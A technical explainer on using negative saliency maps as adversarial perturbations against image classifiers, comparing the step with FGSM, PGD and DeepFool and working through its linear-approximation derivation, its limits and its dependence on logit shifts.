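# Negative saliency as an adversarial direction: attacks and defences built from explanation gradients

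## What are saliency maps and adversarial perturbations?

A saliency map records how strongly each pixel of an image affects the score that a classifier gives to a class. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too small for a person to notice, chosen to make the classifier get the image wrong. Although saliency maps were developed to explain classifiers and adversarial perturbations to break them, both come from the derivative of a classifier's output with respect to its input. Anyone who has the saliency map for the correct class can therefore lower that class's score by moving every pixel value in the direction opposite to its derivative, which is called the negative saliency. Researchers have studied how well this works as an attack on image classifiers, and whether training a classifier on the resulting images makes it harder to fool.

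### Scores, probabilities and gradients

A classifier receives an image $x$ as a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value each, so its list has 3,072 entries. The classifier here is always a neural network, a long chain of simple functions with adjustable weights. It computes a raw score $z_i(x)$, called a *logit*, for each class $i$ and predicts the class with the highest logit. The *margin* is the logit of the true class minus the highest of the other logits, so a negative margin means a wrong prediction.

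Logits can be any real numbers. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

Three classes with logits 4, 2 and 1 get probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. These depend only on the differences between the logits, so adding 10 to all three would not change them. A logit can therefore fall a long way without hurting the prediction if the other logits fall with it.

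A loss is a number that measures how wrong the classifier is on an image $x$ whose true class is $y$. The usual choice is the *cross-entropy loss*, $L(x,y) = -\log p_y(x)$. In the example, the loss is 0.17 if the first class is the true one and 2.17 if the second is. Training adjusts the weights step by step to lower the average loss.

Each of those steps uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Saliency maps and attacks hold the weights fixed and take a gradient with respect to the image instead. This gradient has one entry per input value, and the $k$-th entry is the rate at which the output changes as the $k$-th input value rises. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for such derivatives, computes all 3,072 entries in a single backward pass. The gradient's meaning depends on which output we differentiate. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss, $\nabla_x L(x,y)$, is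 the *loss gradient*, and it depends on every logit. The gradient of the true class's logit alone, $\nabla_x z_y(x)$, is the *saliency map* in the sense relevant to negative saliency.

### Signed gradients and heat maps

The gradient saliency map for deep image classifiers goes back to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. In a linear score, $w^\top x + b$, the size of each weight measures how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it near a given image with a linear function whose weights are the entries of the gradient. They used logits rather than softmax probabilities. They explained this choice when describing a companion technique that generates an image typical of a class, noting that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.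 Sarpong and Commey (2026) still follow this convention in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods. They define an attribution as a list with one number per input feature, and for a classifier with many classes they explain one class's logit. The plain gradient is the simplest attribution, while more elaborate ones, such as integrated gradients, combine many gradients.

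To make their printed map, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of every entry in the gradient and, for a colour image, kept only the largest of the three values at each pixel. The resulting heat map is bright where the class score is sensitive and dark where it is not, but it doesn't show the gradient's sign. If lowering a pixel's red value and raising its blue value would both increase the class score, the map shows a single positive number for that pixel.

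Saliency maps are often easier for people to read when they show the gradient's absolute value. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found this with ImageNet photographs in *SmoothGrad*, and suggested a reason. The gradient would be negative for a dark ball on a bright background, because brightening the ball makes it less visible, and positive for a white ball on a dark background. That difference doesn't help a viewer who wants to know where the network found a ball. They thought the sign was worth keeping on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are always white, because a positive gradient there does indicate evidence for the class.

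Someone who wants to change the score needs to know the sign of each gradient entry. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) explained predictions using the gradient of a class probability. In their account, an entry's sign indicates whether the prediction rises or falls when that feature increases, and its size indicates by how much. They pointed out that in a two-class problem, the negated gradient gives the feature changes that make the other class more probable.

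An image with two pixels, $a$ and $b$, shows why the sign matters. Suppose the logit of the true class is $2a - 3b$. The signed gradient is $(2, -3)$, and the heat map, which drops the sign, is $(2, 3)$. Moving each pixel by 0.1 against the signed gradient lowers $a$ and raises $b$, so the logit falls by 0.5. Moving each pixel by 0.1 against the heat map lowers both, so the logit rises by 0.1. The heat map correctly ranks $b$ as the more sensitive pixel but doesn't show which way to change it.

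### Perturbations under a per-pixel limit

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used a general-purpose optimiser to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a label of their choosing. They found such a change, hard to see by eye, for every sample they tried on every network they studied. The direction of a change matters far more than its size. On one small MNIST network, adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 (on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors.

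Most later work fixes the size in advance and asks how much damage fits inside it. Under the usual limit, an adversarial perturbation is a list of changes $\delta$, one per input value, such that

$$|\delta_k| \le \epsilon \text{ for every } k, \qquad \text{and the classifier gets } x+\delta \text{ wrong.}$$

Papers usually write $\epsilon$ as a fraction of 255 because image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. At $\epsilon = 8/255$, the common setting for CIFAR-10, each value may change by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justified a limit of this kind by arguing that an 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than one level, so a classifier should not respond to a change in which every entry is that small. Researchers have since used limits well above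 one level, and the argument for 8/255 is only that people still see the same object.

Goodfellow and colleagues also supplied the standard one-step attack, the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

FGSM moves each input value by the full $\epsilon$, up where the loss gradient is positive and down where it is negative. It uses only the sign of a gradient and discards the size, which is all that a heat map keeps. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, FGSM made a network misclassify 89.4% of the test images in MNIST, whose images are almost pure black and white and stay readable under large changes.

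One step is a crude way to climb, because the gradient at the starting image may be a poor guide a little further on. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the attack from a random point within the limit. They restarted it 100,000 times on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From these results they conjectured that no attack using only loss gradients would do much better. PGD became the usual standard of comparison for attacks of this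 type.

### Training against the attack

*Adversarial training* defends a classifier by training it on perturbed images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM images, and the error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained a network on images with a random $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ added to each pixel, and it still got 86.2% of the FGSM images wrong. Random changes are as large as FGSM changes but on average have no consistent direction, so they seldom produce hard examples for the network to learn from.

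Mądry and colleagues put the whole procedure into one objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_k| \le \epsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is an attack, a search for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss for the current weights $\theta$. The outer minimum is training, which changes the weights to reduce that worst loss on average. In practice the inner search is approximate, and its quality matters. When Mądry and colleagues used FGSM for this search with a large $\epsilon$, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. Training with PGD did produce real resistance, but it took much more computation, since their CIFAR-10 training used seven PGD steps and so needed seven extra gradient computations before each update of the weights.

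*Clean accuracy* is accuracy on unperturbed images, and *robust accuracy* is accuracy under a stated attack at a stated $\epsilon$. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 adversarially trained models at the same $\epsilon$. The most robust had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. Its clean accuracy was still 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary classifier, and across the collection, clean accuracy averaged 7.6 points below that of an ordinary model of the same or a similar design.

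Any statement of robust accuracy should specify the attack used, because a weak attack makes a defence look more robust than it is. In its guide to attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes a history of defences that their inventors tested against relatively weak attacks and that stronger attacks later broke.

### What the attacker can see

FGSM, PGD and a step against the saliency map all need gradients, so the attacker must have access to the model's internals. NIST calls an attack *white-box* when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and *black-box* when the attacker has little or no knowledge of it but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs.

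A black-box attacker can still use gradients from another model. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker trains a substitute, or *surrogate*, model, computes the perturbation on it, and submits the perturbed image to the target. This works because adversarial examples carry over between models. Szegedy and colleagues found that they did so even between networks trained on entirely separate sets of images. The attacks in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) needed only 800 queries to build the surrogate and caused misclassification rates of 96.19% on a commercial system from Amazon and 88.94% on one from Google.

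Attacks are usually weaker when transferred, and how much weaker depends on the surrogate. Against the robust CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, seven-step PGD left 50.0% accuracy when the attacker had access to the network itself. Accuracy was 64.2% when the perturbations came from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from a copy with ordinary training, only slightly below the accuracy on clean images.

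### How the two ideas met

Simonyan and colleagues' paper on saliency maps and Szegedy and colleagues' paper on adversarial perturbations both appeared in December 2013. Simonyan and colleagues noted that a large derivative marks the pixels that need the least change to affect the class score the most, which is very nearly a description of an adversarial perturbation. They used the maps to find objects in photographs, though, and the unsigned version was enough for that. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues published the signed step, but they used the gradient of the loss rather than the class score.

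Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020), in *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, joined the two. They put the saliency map where FGSM has the loss gradient, and turned the sign around because the aim is now to lower a score and not to raise a loss:

$$x' = x - \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x z_y(x)\big)$$

This is the *negative-saliency step*. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, and it lowered the accuracy of both ordinarily trained networks and networks trained against PGD. Their paper is slightly inconsistent about what a saliency map is. It first defines one as a set of values between 0 and 1 for the presence of the object, which is a heat map, and a sentence later as the gradient of the logit, which is the only one of the two that fits the formula.

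Their larger aim was a defence that required less computation. They had noticed that late in adversarial training, PGD perturbations concentrate on the pixels that distinguish one class from another, much as a saliency map does. If the likeness is close enough, a map computed once and stored could replace the computationally intensive inner attack. Their method, saliency-based adversarial training, builds on this idea. They therefore asked how far an explanation of a correct prediction can substitute for an attack on it, both in fooling a classifier and in training one to resist attacks.

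## Why does a step against the saliency map lower the true class's score?

A small change to one input value alters a logit by roughly the size of the change times that value's entry in the gradient. Write $g = \nabla_x z_y(x)$ for the saliency map. For a perturbation $\delta$, the first-order Taylor expansion of the true class's logit is

$$z_y(x+\delta) \approx z_y(x) + \sum_k g_k\,\delta_k$$

Each term of the sum involves a single input value, so an attacker can choose the changes one at a time. If no change may exceed $\epsilon$, the lowest value that $g_k\delta_k$ can take is $-\epsilon|g_k|$. It takes that value when $\delta_k$ has size $\epsilon$ and the sign opposite to $g_k$. Making this choice for every input value produces the negative-saliency step, and the terms add up to

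$$z_y\big(x-\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g)\big) \approx z_y(x) - \epsilon\sum_k |g_k|$$

As long as the linear approximation holds, no other perturbation within the limit lowers the logit further. The best perturbation depends on how we measure its size. Under a limit on Euclidean length, it would be a multiple of $-g$, with larger changes where the gradient is larger. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved the general rule for the loss in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, and the same algebra applies to a logit.

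### Small changes that add up

Suppose the gradient has an absolute value of 0.05 at each of the 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image. With $\epsilon = 8/255$, changing one value against the gradient lowers the logit by only about 0.0016, but changing all of them lowers it by $3{,}072 \times 0.05 \times 8/255 \approx 4.8$.

A step of the same size with each sign chosen by a coin flip changes the score far less. Each value still moves the score by 0.0016, but up or down with equal chance, so the expected total change is zero. The typical change is the standard deviation, $0.0016 \times \sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 0.09$, about 55 times smaller than 4.8.

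The factor of 55 is the largest possible for an image of this size, reached only when every gradient entry has the same magnitude. If the gradient were spread evenly over 300 input values and zero elsewhere, the factor would be $\sqrt{300}$, or about 17. A map concentrated on a few pixels therefore gives the attacker less advantage over noise than a diffuse map does.

The change in the score also depends on the number of input values. For a linear score with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, Goodfellow and colleagues put the change at $\epsilon m n$, which grows in proportion to $n$ if $m$ stays fixed. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still explains adversarial examples as many small coordinate changes that together produce a large shift in the score. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that $m$ shrinks as $n$ grows, because standard practice is to initialise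 a unit's weights at a size proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The total change therefore grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. Quadrupling the number of pixels in the example would halve the typical gradient entry to 0.025 and double the fall in the logit to 9.6. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this growth rate for the loss gradient of common network designs at the start of training, and found in experiments that it persisted afterwards unless they regularised the networks strongly.

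### What it takes to change the label

Because the other logits may fall along with the true class's, Mangla and colleagues start from the condition for a changed label. They define an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change $e$ that alters the predicted class, and assume that every logit is linear near the image:

$$z_i(x+e) \approx z_i(x) + e^\top \nabla_x z_i(x)$$

The prediction changes when some other class $j$ overtakes the true class $y$, so that $z_j(x+e) > z_y(x+e)$. Substituting the linear approximation and rearranging gives

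$$e^\top\big(\nabla_x z_j(x) - \nabla_x z_y(x)\big) > z_y(x) - z_j(x)$$

The right-hand side is the true class's lead over class $j$, and the left-hand side is the amount by which $e$ reduces that lead. For a given Euclidean length of $e$, the reduction is largest when $e$ points along $\nabla_x z_j(x) - \nabla_x z_y(x)$, so the shortest step to class $j$ is in this direction. It balances lowering the true class's logit against raising class $j$'s.

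These steps closely follow a proof by Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. Their result also includes the distance to the nearest decision boundary, the surface on which two classes tie for the highest logit:

$$\rho(x) = \min_{j \ne y} \frac{z_y(x) - z_j(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y(x) - \nabla_x z_j(x)\rVert}$$

The nearest class in this sense is not always the runner-up. For example, a class that trails by 1 with a gradient difference of length 0.5 is at distance 2, while a class that trails by 3 with a gradient difference of length 3 is at distance 1.

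Mangla and colleagues are imprecise about two details. They first define the class $y$ as the predicted class and later treat it as the correct one, which makes no difference for correctly classified images. They also derive the direction for Euclidean length and take its sign only at the end, to respect the per-pixel limit. Taking the sign of the gradient difference is correct for a given rival, but the nearest rival can change, because the denominator of the distance to each rival becomes the sum of the absolute entries of the gradient difference instead of its Euclidean length.

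### Searching for the nearest class

An attack that carries out the whole calculation already existed. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, gave a version for the per-pixel limit. DeepFool computes the gradient of every class's logit and works out, for each rival, the smallest $\epsilon$ that would erase the predicted class's lead if the logits were linear:

$$\epsilon_j = \frac{z_y(x) - z_j(x)}{\sum_k \big|\partial_k z_j(x) - \partial_k z_y(x)\big|}$$

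Here $\partial_k$ is the derivative with respect to the $k$-th input value. DeepFool picks the rival class with the smallest $\epsilon_j$ and moves every input value by that amount, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient difference. Because the logits are not linear, it recomputes everything at the new image and repeats until the label changes. The search can end exactly on a boundary, so DeepFool lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to cross it.

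On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.8% of the image's largest pixel value, against 2.4% for FGSM. On another, the figures were 1.5% and 2.8%. Part of the gap arises because DeepFool fits the size of the perturbation to each image, while FGSM used a single $\epsilon$ just large enough to fool the network on 90% of images. DeepFool was also slower, and its Euclidean version took 1,100 milliseconds per image on the first network, against 180 for FGSM. DeepFool chooses the rival class greedily, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not guarantee that it finds the smallest perturbation.

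The search needs a gradient for each class, which means ten per image on CIFAR-10 and a hundred on CIFAR-100. Mangla and colleagues thought this was too much computation, so they looked for a direction that needs only the true class's gradient. The saving is modest for their own training method, because it uses maps computed once and stored, and the search would also need to run only once per image. Training against five-step PGD computes five extra gradients per image in every pass through the data, and they trained their PGD baseline for 100 passes. Ten gradients per image would take about as much computation as the attacks in two of those passes, and a hundred would take about as much as the attacks in twenty.

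### Replacing the search with one logit

A two-class network can have a single output, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. If the true class's logit is $z_y$, the other class's logit is then $-z_y$, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount. Subtracting the true class's gradient from the other class's gives $-2\nabla_x z_y(x)$, which points exactly along the negative saliency.

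Goodfellow and colleagues tested this case with a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its single logit is linear in the pixels, so FGSM and the negative-saliency step are the same, and they give the most damaging perturbation within the limit $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.25$, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The two steps can differ in a two-class network with separate outputs, because one logit need not be the negative of the other.

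For more classes, Mangla and colleagues propose to keep $-\nabla_x z_y(x)$ and justify it by analogy. They treat the task as $k$ binary problems, one for each class, so that the alternative to the true class again has the logit $-z_y$. They then average the perturbation directions across the binary problems and write the result as

$$\nabla_x\Big(\sum_{j\ne y} z_j(x) - k\,z_y(x)\Big)$$

They assume that every wrong class is equally likely to be the nearest, and conclude that $-\nabla_x z_y(x)$ is "the most conservative option in the expected sense".

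The formula mistakenly subtracts the true class's gradient $k$ times. It should do so $k-1$ times, because the sum has one gradient difference for each wrong class. With ten classes this hardly changes the direction. A larger problem is that the formula doesn't match the $k$ binary problems in the text. There, the attacker wants to lower the true class's logit and raise each of the others, so the average would contain $-\nabla_x z_y(x)$ once and $+\nabla_x z_j(x)$ once for every rival. The rivals' gradients, which the shortcut discards, could then easily outweigh the true class's gradient, which it keeps.

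The binary reading also misdescribes a softmax classifier because it makes the true class's probability depend on $z_y$ alone, through $1/(1+e^{-z_y})$. For the earlier logits of 4, 2 and 1, this formula gives the first class 98%, while softmax gives it 84%. Under softmax, the logit for "the true class against the rest" is $z_y - \log\sum_{j\ne y}e^{z_j}$, and its gradient involves every class, as the loss gradient does.

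Mangla and colleagues neither define "most conservative" nor prove it. A weaker statement is true. If every rival is equally likely to be the nearest, the average gradient difference is the direction that most reduces the expected lead over the nearest rival, for a given Euclidean length. This average is

$$\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne y}\nabla_x z_j(x) - \nabla_x z_y(x)$$

and the shortcut drops its first term. That would be reasonable if the rivals' gradients largely cancelled. Nine gradients of equal length at right angles to one another average to a vector a third as long, and ninety-nine to one about a tenth as long. But a network computes all its logits from the same final layer of features, so there is no general reason to expect their gradients to be unrelated.

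The assumption of equal likelihood fits results on CIFAR-10 poorly. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around each of 100 test images for 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which a decision boundary was close. They used entropy to measure how evenly the wrong classes across those boundaries were distributed, with higher entropy meaning a more even spread. An equal spread over nine wrong classes would have an entropy of at least 2.2. For an ordinarily trained network, entropy ranged from 1.01 for cars to 1.79 for trucks, so a few wrong classes accounted for most of the nearby boundaries. Adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes, but the highest value was still only 1.98.

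A small example shows how the shortcut can give a worse step. An image has two input values, and the classifier has linear logits for the true class and two rivals, A and B, with $\epsilon = 0.5$. The negative-saliency step lowers both input values. The step towards A follows the sign of the gradient difference for A, $(-2, 1)$, so it lowers the first value and raises the second.

| Class | Gradient | Logit at the start | After the negative-saliency step | After the step towards A |
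|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class | (2, 1) | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| A | (0, 2) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (−1, −1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The negative-saliency step lowers the true class's logit by 1.5, but the prediction stays correct because A's logit falls too. The step towards A lowers the true logit by only 0.5 but raises A's by 1, so the classifier gets the image wrong. DeepFool's formula puts A's boundary at $\epsilon = 0.33$, while the negative-saliency step changes the label only at $\epsilon = 0.8$, when it reaches B. Averaging over the rivals wouldn't have helped here, because the average gradient difference, $(-2.5, -0.5)$, has the same signs as the negative saliency. Mangla and colleagues leave reasoning about the closest class to future work.

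### Where the linear approximation fails

The derivation requires the logits to be close to linear over the whole step. Mangla and colleagues take this assumption from Etmann and colleagues and write that their use of ReLU activations ensures it. A ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two states, every logit is exactly a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The weights depend on which units are active, so the gradient jumps when a perturbation switches a unit on or off.

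A ReLU network is therefore linear in some region around almost every image, but that region may be smaller than the perturbation. Etmann and colleagues' distance formula is exact only if the linear region extends at least to the nearest decision boundary, a condition they describe as "typically violated in practice". The formula can still be a good approximation if the weights change little from one region to the next. They compared it with the distances that a slower, optimisation-based attack found for 1,000 images each from MNIST and ImageNet, and the two correlated closely. However, they had trained those networks with a penalty on large loss gradients, which they conjectured made the ImageNet networks more linear, so the correlation is weaker evidence that the formula works for networks trained without the penalty.

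The linear approximation fails at perturbations far smaller than the usual attack sizes, according to a newer measurement. Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak et al. (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, perturbed the inputs of image encoders, the part of a classifier before the final linear layer, until the encoder's response differed from the gradient's prediction by more than 10% in size or direction. Along random directions, the median image reached that point when pixels had changed by 0.05 to 0.31 grey levels, depending on the encoder. A step with $\epsilon = 8/255$ changes each value by eight grey levels.

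Their test of ODIN comes closest to a negative-saliency step. ODIN, a method for recognising images unlike the training data, takes one gradient-sign step of 0.357 grey levels to raise the classifier's confidence. At ODIN's settings, confidence amounts to the top logit minus the average logit, so the step resembles a negative-saliency step in reverse. On four ImageNet classifiers, the score moved in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of images, but the median change was only 31% to 64% of the predicted size. A step of 8/255 is 22 times longer, so the fall of 4.8 in the earlier example is probably a considerable overestimate for a real network, even if the logit does go down.

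DeepFool's first step gives a similar result. It includes the 2% overshoot, so it would change the label of every image if the logits were linear. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that it changed the label of only 8.5% to 39.4% of images, depending on the classifier, even though the median step was at most 0.13 grey levels. The lead over the rival class shrank by 66% to 94% of the predicted amount, so the direction was useful but the step was too short.

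Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concluded from their experiments that the first-order term dominates in practice, but Szymkowiak and colleagues list the perturbation size used in that work among those beyond the linear range for most images. Both findings can hold because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues related a network's average gradient size to its average vulnerability. Average gradient size can rank networks correctly even if the gradient overstates the change for any single image.

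A step in the right direction can still lower the logit less than predicted because of curvature. If the logit's slope along the step shrinks steadily and reaches zero at the end, the total fall is half the predicted one, or 2.4 in the example. If the slope reaches zero earlier, the rest of the step raises the logit again. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw a related failure on some datasets, where no value of $\epsilon$ was large enough for FGSM to fool the network on every image. PGD can follow the curve because it recomputes the gradient along the way, unlike a single step along a stored map.

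Adversarial training does not always lengthen the linear range. Szymkowiak and colleagues found a median range of 0.23 grey levels for a ResNet-50 without adversarial training, 0.38 after training against per-pixel perturbations of up to 4/255, and 0.09 after training against perturbations of up to 8/255. Paiton and colleagues measured curvature directly and found that adversarial training makes decision boundaries flatter, but a flat boundary shows only that two logits are equal along a nearly flat surface. Each logit can still curve on either side of it.

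## How does it differ from the standard attack, and when can it backfire?

FGSM and the negative-saliency step differ only in which gradient's signs they use. FGSM uses the loss gradient, which depends on every logit, while the negative-saliency step uses the gradient of the true class's logit alone. The two steps can therefore move a pixel in opposite directions. If this happens at enough of the pixels that matter, the negative-saliency step backfires and makes the classifier more confident in the correct class.

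### What the loss gradient contains

Putting the softmax formula into $L = -\log p_y$ gives

$$L(x,y) = -z_y(x) + \log\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}$$

The gradient of the second term is the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the classes' probabilities. Since the probabilities add up to 1, we can regroup the whole gradient by wrong class:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j\ne y} p_j\,\big(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

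Each bracket is the direction towards one wrong class, the same gradient difference that DeepFool computes. DeepFool selects one of these directions, while the loss gradient combines them all, weighting each by the probability of its class.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, derived a version that makes the comparison with negative saliency easier. They wanted to explain why a classifier chose one class over the others, and they called their method *weighted contrast*. Applied to the loss, it reads

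$$\nabla_x L = (1-p_y)\Big(\sum_{j\ne y}\alpha_j\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y\Big), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_y}$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ are the wrong classes' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. The factor in front is positive, so it doesn't change the signs. FGSM's direction is therefore the negative saliency plus a weighted average of the wrong classes' gradients.

In the earlier three-class example, the logits were 5 for the true class, 4 for A and 1 for B. That average gives A 95% of the weight and B 5%, and the bracket comes to about $(-2.05, 0.86)$. FGSM therefore takes the step towards A, which changed the label when the negative-saliency step did not. FGSM can also favour the wrong class, because the weights depend only on the logits. A class whose logit is just below the true class's gets more weight than one whose logit is further below, even if the second class has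 the closer decision boundary.

The two steps disagree at a pixel only if the rivals' average gradient has the same sign as the true class's gradient and is larger. Moving such a pixel against the saliency map lowers the true class's logit, but it lowers the rivals' logits more. To first order, FGSM raises the loss by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute entries of the loss gradient. For the negative-saliency step, the entries where the two steps disagree count against this sum instead of towards it:

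$$\Delta L \approx \epsilon\Big(\sum_{\text{agree}}|\partial_k L| - \sum_{\text{disagree}}|\partial_k L|\Big)$$

So the negative-saliency step can at best match FGSM, and it backfires when the second sum is larger than the first. This holds only while the loss is close to linear. At a perturbation size of 8/255 it usually isn't, so comparing the two attacks there requires measurement.

### A map of the probability gives FGSM

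The log-probability of the true class is the loss with its sign reversed. The gradient of the probability itself is $\nabla_x p_y = -p_y\nabla_x L$, as Lerma and Lucas (2023) show in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* Since $p_y$ is positive, all three gradients lead to the same step:

$$x - \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x p_y) \;=\; x - \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \log p_y) \;=\; x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

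A sign step against a saliency map is exactly FGSM if the map is computed from the class probability, as it was by Baehrens and colleagues in 2009, five years before Goodfellow and colleagues published FGSM. Negative saliency is a separate attack only if the map is computed from the logit, as it is by Simonyan and colleagues and in the formula of Mangla and colleagues.

People often don't say whether they have explained the logit or the probability. Wang and Wang note that classifiers in PyTorch, a popular programming library, usually end at the logits. Tools built on it therefore often explain the logit, even with methods designed for the probability. Grad-CAM, a popular heat-map method, uses gradients with respect to a late layer of the network. Lerma and Lucas found that its inventors used logits, but some implementations use probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for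 High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found no clear distinction between the two in current attribution methods. Two researchers who both step against "the saliency map" may therefore be running different attacks.

### One classifier, many logit maps

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) pointed out a deeper problem with the logit map in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding any function $g(x)$ of the image to every logit leaves every probability unchanged for every image, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of softmax and cancels. The loss and its gradient are therefore unchanged too, but the saliency map changes from $\nabla_x z_y$ to $\nabla_x z_y + \nabla_x g$.

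Suppose we subtract twice the highest logit from every logit. The classifier would give the same probabilities as before, so FGSM would work equally well. But for every correctly classified image, the true class's logit would change from $z_y$ to $-z_y$, which would flip every sign in the saliency map. The saliency attack would then move each pixel in exactly the wrong direction, and a defender could present its failure as robustness.

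Srinivas and Fleuret gave a short proof of this. They also showed that loss gradients are not entirely safe, because adding a tiny, high-frequency ripple to the loss barely changes its value but can change its gradient a great deal. The ripple slightly alters the classifier, whereas shifting all the logits equally leaves its probabilities unchanged.

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), Lerma and Lucas altered VGG19, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet. They summed the activations at the top-left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. Using the original network's logits, Grad-CAM had located a soccer ball in a photograph. On the altered network, it highlighted the upper-left corner instead, and did the same for a different class. Maps computed from the probabilities did not change.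 The evidence is a handful of heat maps, and neither pair of authors attacked an altered network. But the same algebra applies to pixel gradients, so the negative-saliency step would change too.

Shifting the logits is different from shifting the input, which Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) studied in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. They added a constant to every input image and adjusted the biases in the network's first layer to compensate. Methods that multiply the gradient by the image gave different maps for the two networks, but the plain gradient was identical, so this shift does not change negative saliency.

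### A two-class example

Suppose a softmax classifier has two classes, two input values and linear logits. The true class leads by a margin of 0.3. Its logit has gradient $(2, 1)$, and its rival's has gradient $(3, -1)$. The negative-saliency step lowers both input values by $\epsilon$. The loss gradient points along the rival's gradient minus the true class's, $(1, -2)$, so FGSM raises the first value and lowers the second.

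Adding $-2$ times the second input value to both logits leaves the probabilities the same, but the true class's gradient becomes $(2, -1)$ and the rival's becomes $(3, -3)$. The difference is still $(1, -2)$, so FGSM takes the same step as before. The negative-saliency step now lowers the first value and raises the second.

| Logits | Attack | Step | Change in true logit | Change in rival logit | Change in margin |
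|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Negative saliency | $(-\epsilon, -\epsilon)$ | $-3\epsilon$ | $-2\epsilon$ | $-\epsilon$ |
| Original | FGSM | $(+\epsilon, -\epsilon)$ | $+\epsilon$ | $+4\epsilon$ | $-3\epsilon$ |
| Shifted | Negative saliency | $(-\epsilon, +\epsilon)$ | $-3\epsilon$ | $-6\epsilon$ | $+3\epsilon$ |
| Shifted | FGSM | $(+\epsilon, -\epsilon)$ | $+3\epsilon$ | $+6\epsilon$ | $-3\epsilon$ |

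Both attacks work with the original logits, but FGSM reaches the boundary at $\epsilon = 0.1$, while negative saliency needs $\epsilon = 0.3$. FGSM reaches it even though it raises the true class's logit, because it raises the rival class's logit faster.

With the shifted logits, the negative-saliency step still lowers the true class's logit by $3\epsilon$, as derived, but it lowers the rival's by $6\epsilon$. The margin therefore grows by $3\epsilon$, the largest increase possible for a step of this size. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, the probability of the true class rises from 57% to 71%, while FGSM would reduce it to 43%.

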